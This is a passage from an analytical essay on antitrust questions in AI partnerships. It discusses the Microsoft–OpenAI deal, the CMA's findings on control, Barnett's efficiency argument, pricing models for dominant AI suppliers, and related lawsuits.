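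Anthropic's decision reduced interoperability, and Anthropic had a competing coding tool, but this was not annexation in the full sense because Anthropic did not control Windsurf. The case is more useful as evidence of what happens when a platform buys a tool. The prospect of a sale to OpenAI led Anthropic to withdraw, so OpenAI would not have had to bias Windsurf against Claude. Competitors may reasonably refuse to supply a tool that a rival owns, since the rival could learn from their customers' usage. A purchase can therefore end multi-homing even if the buyer intends to run the tool fairly. Claude's return after the sale collapsed supports this explanation, though a single case can't show how often this would happen.

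SpaceX, which owns the developer of the Grok models, has sought control of Cursor. This case is closer to the travel app in the 2021 draft, because the owner of one model would run a tool that people use to choose among competing models. It would count as annexation if programmers stopped using other models because SpaceX made Grok the default, slowed the other models' connections or withheld new features from them. But Grok is not the leading model for coding, so on Athey and Scott Morton's reasoning SpaceX would gain more from keeping Cursor open, and the same purchase by OpenAI or Anthropic would deserve more suspicion.

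### Assistants as the tools

An AI assistant can also visit other kinds of platform, such as online shops and car services, on a person's behalf. Someone who wants running shoes might ask it to check several shops, and someone planning a trip might ask it to compare two car services.

Some owners of leading platforms already run assistants. FTC staff noted that Amazon had added a chatbot to its shopping app and was reportedly using Anthropic's model in its voice assistant, Alexa. Google had put AI-written answers at the top of its search results and begun to show ads with them.

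Bias in these products is not always annexation. People who use the chatbot inside Amazon's app have already decided to look at Amazon, so the chatbot probably isn't a multi-homing tool, and nobody would expect it to recommend another shop. Alexa would be a better candidate for annexation if people used it to compare shops and Amazon hid cheaper offers from elsewhere. A leading marketplace could also let its own assistant place orders and block independent assistants from doing so. Bias in an assistant might be harder to notice than bias in a travel app, because an assistant can recommend one option and leave out the alternatives.

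The partnerships themselves matter less here, because Amazon controls Alexa whichever company supplies the model. A partnership would add to the danger mainly if it stopped the developer from offering a good independent assistant, or gave one platform the only license to a model that other assistants needed. Microsoft had an exclusive license to OpenAI's technology until April 2026, but OpenAI continued to offer ChatGPT directly to the public. To annex ChatGPT, Microsoft would have to influence how ChatGPT treats services that compete with Microsoft's, for example by making it send people to Bing and stop using other search engines. Even that might at first strengthen competition in search, because Bing is much smaller than Google's search engine.

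### What a dominant AI supplier could charge

Athey and Scott Morton's 2025 paper on AI, competition and welfare deals with a later stage of the problem, when AI suppliers already have market power. In their model, businesses decide whether to adopt AI imported from abroad. Adoption lowers a business's costs and displaces some workers, whose wages fall as they look for jobs elsewhere. The fees for the AI leave the country.

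The supplier can charge a business a usage fee, which rises with the amount of AI it uses, and an access fee, which is a fixed charge for using the AI at all. Suppose a delivery company pays $1 per order and $50,000 a year. The $1 makes every order more expensive to handle, so the company raises its prices. The $50,000 doesn't change the cost of one more order, but a company that expected to earn only $40,000 a year before paying it would not open. Access fees therefore leave customers with fewer businesses and less variety.

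Athey and Scott Morton show that a monopolist will typically use both fees and, if a government caps only one, will recover the money through the other. They find that regulating both, together with policies that help displaced workers into new jobs, can raise national welfare. How high the usage fee can go depends on what displaced workers could earn elsewhere, probably because a business can more easily do without AI if those workers would accept low pay.

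Athey and Scott Morton also identify conditions for "double harm", in which some workers lose real wages when cheap AI replaces them and lose again when its price rises. An AI supplier could cause both losses by attracting businesses with low prices and raising them after its competitors have gone. Annexation is one way those competitors might be driven out.

That link is an inference, because the 2025 model deals with pricing power, not annexation. It shows the harm that market power in AI could cause, but not whether Microsoft's deal with OpenAI or Amazon's with Anthropic creates such power. Its results also apply most directly to countries that import AI. In the United States, where these companies are based, much of the fee income would stay in the country, so the national loss would be smaller even if the displaced workers were no better off.

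## The case against, and the evidence on the disputed points

Jonathan Barnett, a law professor at the University of Southern California, argues in *A “Minority Report” on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem* (2026) that AI partnerships mostly help competition. He compares regulators to the police in the film *Minority Report*, who arrest people for crimes they have not yet committed. He mainly criticizes the theory of monopoly leverage, which holds that a company can use its dominance of one market to take over a neighbouring one, but much of his argument also applies to annexation.

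### Barnett's efficiency argument

Barnett sees the partnerships as an ordinary division of labour between large technology companies, which have the money and the data centres, and small developers, which are often better at research. Leading models are expensive to build. OpenAI reportedly spent several billion dollars to launch ChatGPT and spends billions more each year to run it. Even DeepSeek, a Chinese developer known for working cheaply, spent about $500 million on development and infrastructure by industry analysts' estimates. Venture capital funds may not risk such sums, and a company without revenue can't easily sell shares to the public.

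He argues that Microsoft's support also increased competition. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind modern chatbots, in 2017, yet OpenAI overtook Google. By December 2025 ChatGPT had about 75% of the US chatbot market, compared with 9.4% for Microsoft's Copilot, 7.4% for Perplexity and almost 6% for Google's Gemini. OpenAI had also begun to compete with Google in search.

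Barnett argues that anyone who calls the partnership anticompetitive has to show how an independent developer could have raised the money and entered the market about as quickly another way. Otherwise the critic is comparing a real deal with an ideal that was never available, a mistake the economist Harold Demsetz called the "nirvana fallacy". Barnett warns that if regulators obstruct these deals, only the large platforms may be able to afford to build models.

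This is a strong argument for letting Microsoft invest, but a weaker defence of every term Microsoft obtained. Anthropic raised billions from both Amazon and Google without making either its only cloud provider, so investors did not always require exclusivity. The comparison is imperfect, because Microsoft first invested more than three years before ChatGPT's success showed that there was a mass market, and it may have wanted exclusivity in return for the greater risk. Even so, a term that was reasonable in 2019 could have become harmful once OpenAI was the leading developer.

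Barnett accepts that bundling and exclusive contracts can harm competition. His example is Microsoft, which gave away its browser with Windows and used nearly exclusive contracts to keep Netscape, an early browser maker, out of the main distribution channels. He adds that such conduct is harmful only if the excluded company is at least as efficient as the one excluding it, since the law would otherwise protect worse competitors and harm customers.

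That condition is hard to apply where efficiency depends on size. In Athey and Scott Morton's travel-app example, car service Y has higher costs per trip because X has diverted its riders. A regulator who compared the two companies after the diversion would find Y less efficient and might clear X for that reason.

Open models are a more serious difficulty for the annexation theory. Meta and others offer some of their models for free, and DeepSeek built its R1 chatbot partly from Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. Barnett compares open models to Android, Google's free phone software. As Android spread, the share of phones running Nokia's Symbian fell from 37% in early 2009 to 4% five years later. The largest harm in the annexation theory comes after competitors have closed, but an open model remains available even if its developer fails. Many businesses would still run it on machines rented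 from a cloud company, which could make it slow or awkward to use.

Barnett's count of investments is less persuasive. He lists 648 investments in AI firms by 13 large technology companies between July 2019 and December 2025, but that total counts Anthropic once for each of its investors. He also gives two figures for Microsoft, 25 firms in a table and about 96 in the text. Most of the firms make tools and applications, and small stakes in them do little to offset the more than $13 billion that Microsoft has put into OpenAI.

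### Whether Microsoft controls OpenAI

Barnett doubts that Microsoft could dominate AI through a company in which it has only a minority stake and no voting rights. The UK Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) investigated Microsoft's power over OpenAI using both companies' internal documents, and published its reasoning in *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025).

UK merger law recognises three levels of power over another company. Material influence is the ability to affect the other company's commercial policy, de facto control is the ability to determine it, and the highest level is a controlling legal interest. The CMA can review a deal in which a company acquires one of these or moves up from one to the next. Microsoft acknowledged that it had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019, so the CMA had to decide whether Microsoft had moved up to de facto control.

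The inquiry opened in December 2023, shortly after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive and reinstated him within days. Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman and any employee who wanted to follow him. The CMA concluded that Microsoft was influential but did not drive these events. Microsoft had less than an hour's notice of the dismissal, and a large majority of OpenAI's staff had threatened to resign.

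Computing power gave Microsoft more leverage over OpenAI, because OpenAI's needs were growing fast and for years it could buy only from Microsoft. The CMA found that this dependence gave Microsoft a way to put significant pressure on OpenAI. It also found that the dependence affected OpenAI's ability to sell its products and to work with some companies that used other clouds.

Microsoft had an exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology, apart from OpenAI's own right to use it and exceptions such as AGI. OpenAI also had to host all its models and services on Azure. In early 2023 OpenAI approached Microsoft about working with a company whose software competed with a Microsoft product, and the collaboration did not go ahead. Apple's plan to put ChatGPT into its devices went ahead, but Microsoft "seems to have been content" with that deal.

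These findings conflict with Barnett's claim that OpenAI's relationship with Microsoft was not exclusive. The CMA had the contracts, so its account deserves more weight. Barnett also uses OpenAI's deal with Apple as one of his main examples of OpenAI's freedom to deal with Microsoft's competitors, but a deal that Microsoft didn't mind is weak evidence of that freedom.

OpenAI's evidence changed during the inquiry. It first told the CMA that Microsoft had neither material influence nor control. In September 2024 it described Microsoft's position in relation to five critical inputs and gave examples of how Microsoft used them. OpenAI was then planning a corporate restructuring and wanted more computing power, so it had reasons to emphasise the pressure from Microsoft. Nevertheless, the CMA's review of internal documents broadly supported OpenAI's later account.

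The CMA still decided, on 5 March 2025, that Microsoft had a high level of material influence but not de facto control. OpenAI had raised money from other investors and pursued business that did not suit Microsoft. The CMA gave particular weight to recent changes that reduced OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft for computing power. Microsoft had announced the most important of these in January 2025, while the inquiry was open, so a decision a year earlier might have gone the other way.

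The CMA did not decide whether the partnership harmed competition, because without a change in the level of control it had no power to review the deal under merger law. One of its concerns had been that Microsoft might restrict other cloud companies' and software makers' access to OpenAI's models.

The history of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI supports the argument that merger law can miss power held through partial stakes and computing contracts. In 2019 the CMA saw no reason to investigate because OpenAI was not selling anything in the UK. Microsoft invested another $10 billion in January 2023, and the CMA again declined to investigate, because Microsoft probably already had material influence and the new agreements had not changed that. By the time OpenAI became important, it was too late to review the original stake. A large company can therefore gain influence over a start-up early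 and greatly increase it later without a review, as long as that influence stays within the same legal category.

But UK law does take contracts into account. The CMA treated computing supply and technology licences as possible sources of control, and other parts of competition law can reach restrictive agreements without a merger. The gap is mainly one of timing, and one possible remedy is advance notice. In its case about Google's search engine, the US Department of Justice asked for advance notice of Google's AI investments, including those too small for the usual merger filings. Barnett describes this request but considers it excessive.

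Microsoft would not need to control OpenAI to practise annexation through a model catalogue, because it already owns the catalogue. Suppose, using invented dollar figures, that Microsoft earns $20 whenever a customer buys a model there, and that OpenAI makes a $40 profit if the customer chooses its model. Microsoft's 27% stake gives it an indirect claim on $10.80 of that profit, so it gains more from selling OpenAI's model than a rival's, even if OpenAI makes every decision independently.

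Better evidence on control would show every deal OpenAI wanted to make, which ones Microsoft opposed, and what happened next. To detect a biased catalogue, a regulator would need to compare OpenAI's models with those of developers in which Microsoft had no stake. It would need to know how soon Microsoft listed each model and how well the model ran on Microsoft's cloud compared with other clouds.

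### Whether customers and developers could use rivals

Barnett shows that developers now deal with several large companies. OpenAI signed an $11.9 billion computing contract with CoreWeave in March 2025 and a deal with Google's cloud that June. He also cites OpenAI's 2024 agreement with Oracle, but Oracle announced it as an extension of Microsoft's Azure AI platform, so it is weaker evidence of independence from Microsoft. In August 2025 Oracle reportedly agreed to offer Google's Gemini models to its own cloud customers. OpenAI has also been free to sell its API through any cloud since April 2026, which supports Barnett's point.

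These deals concern where developers buy computing power and sell their models. But the annexation theory depends on whether customers use several models (multi-homing), which market shares don't show. ChatGPT would have a 75% share if 75 of 100 people used only ChatGPT and the other 25 never used it. It would also have a 75% share if all 100 asked ChatGPT three of every four questions and asked another model the fourth. Annexation would be a much greater threat to the second group, because they would have more multi-homing to lose.

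The CMA's separate study of the cloud market provisionally found in January 2025 that business customers rated OpenAI's models as the best available, but that access to AI models had not yet been a strong reason for choosing a cloud provider. This weakens the idea that Azure's exclusivity pulled large numbers of customers away from other clouds. Microsoft's cloud sales could still have grown if customers bought OpenAI's models through Azure and kept the rest of their business elsewhere. The exclusivity would then have led those customers to use two clouds, which is the opposite of what the annexation theory predicts.

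Either competition or regulatory pressure could explain the end of exclusivity. The commercial explanation has good support. The UK's CMA linked the January 2025 changes to OpenAI's demand for computing power, and Microsoft received benefits in return for its concessions, including OpenAI's commitment to spend a further $250 billion on Azure. Microsoft also made its largest concessions in October 2025 and April 2026, after the CMA had closed its inquiry into the partnership.

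Regulatory scrutiny may still have helped. Microsoft gave up its observer seat on OpenAI's board in July 2024, while the UK inquiry and the FTC staff's study were both under way. While negotiating with Microsoft, OpenAI could also tell regulators about terms it disliked, which may have strengthened its position. Commercial pressure probably explains most of the change in the computing terms, but OpenAI had unusual bargaining power because its products were successful. A smaller developer might not have gained the same freedom.

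Records of the negotiations would show how much the companies worried about regulators. It would also help to know whether less prominent developers, with less bargaining power and little attention from regulators, won similar concessions. The most useful evidence on how exclusivity affected customers would be what individual businesses spent on each model and each cloud before and after April 2026. If many businesses began using OpenAI's models alongside others once Amazon could sell them, exclusivity had probably been holding back multi-homing. If they just moved their existing OpenAI spending from Azure to Amazon, exclusivity had probably been only an inconvenience.

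### Whether subscribers paid more

On 13 October 2025 a group of ChatGPT Plus subscribers sued Microsoft, but not OpenAI, in the federal court for the Northern District of California. The *Bryant et al v Microsoft Corporation complaint* (2025) calls Microsoft OpenAI's "horizontal competitor". It alleges that Microsoft limited OpenAI's access to computing power while promoting its own chatbot, and that this limit had inflated ChatGPT's prices since the service began. The plaintiffs asked for triple damages and for "the divestiture or segregation" of Microsoft's generative AI business, according to Mealey's *Microsoft Accused Of Harming Competition With OpenAI Partnership* (2025).

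Microsoft said publicly that the partnership "promotes competition, innovation, and responsible AI development" (PYMNTS). In its motion to dismiss, quoted by the news service MLex, Microsoft said the subscribers' theory "makes no economic sense". It also argued that any injury was indirect and speculative, and that the claims should go to arbitration if they were not dismissed (Miller 2026, *Microsoft wants ChatGPT subscribers' US claims sent to arbitration or dismissed*).

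In September 2026 Judge P. Casey Pitts refused to order arbitration but dismissed the antitrust claim. Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed* describes the case as narrowed, so another claim may have survived. On a motion to dismiss, a court decides whether a complaint makes a valid legal claim, and it usually assumes that the factual allegations are true. The dismissal is a clear setback for the subscribers, but it is not a finding that exclusivity had no effect on prices.

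The CMA's findings give some support to the first step of the subscribers' argument, because they link Microsoft's hold over computing power to OpenAI's ability to sell its products. Whether Microsoft would have had an incentive to restrict OpenAI is less clear, since it profits when OpenAI does well. Barnett reports that Microsoft was entitled to 20% of OpenAI's profits, up to a cap. Suppose OpenAI loses $10 of profit with each departing subscriber, and Copilot gains $10 from each one it attracts. Microsoft would lose $2 per departure, so a restriction would be profitable if more than one in five of the departing subscribers chose Copilot.

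In December 2025, ChatGPT held 75% of the US chatbot market and Copilot held 9.4%, or about 38% of the remainder. If that share of departing ChatGPT subscribers had switched to Copilot, the restriction would have been profitable for Microsoft. But Microsoft would also lose cloud revenue from OpenAI unless it could rent the same machines to someone else. If that cost it another $3 per departure, half of the departing subscribers would have to choose Copilot for the restriction to be profitable. The subscribers' theory is therefore not absurd, although Microsoft suggests it is, but it depends on figures that only the companies have. It also has to account for the billions of dollars and the supercomputers that Microsoft provided to OpenAI.

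The best evidence on whether exclusivity limited OpenAI's computing power would be Azure's records of how much OpenAI requested and received, along with evidence of whether other providers had capacity to spare. Other providers' capacity matters because a general shortage of AI chips could have limited OpenAI even without exclusivity. Economists could also compare ChatGPT's prices, usage limits and speed with those of other chatbots before and after OpenAI gained access to new suppliers. Prices alone may not show a shortage, because a company short of computing power can ration its service without raising the price.

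Even if the subscribers proved all this, they would not have proved annexation. They allege that Microsoft restricted a competitor's supply of something it needed, not that it misused a multi-homing tool. The alleged scheme did not stop ChatGPT subscribers from also using Claude or Gemini, and higher ChatGPT prices would have given people more reason to try those alternatives.

A lawsuit over Apple's integration of ChatGPT into its devices is somewhat closer to the theory, because people use a phone to reach many AI services. Elon Musk's companies X and xAI accused Apple and OpenAI of conspiring to monopolise the markets for smartphones and AI chatbots. Scarcella reported for Reuters that a Texas judge let the case proceed without ruling on its merits. Apple has since settled, but the case against OpenAI continues, according to Law360's *OpenAI Can't See SpaceXAI, Apple Antitrust Settlement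 Terms*. This would be annexation only if Apple had a leading AI platform of its own to protect, or a large enough interest in OpenAI's success, and used its control of the phone to discourage people from using other chatbots.
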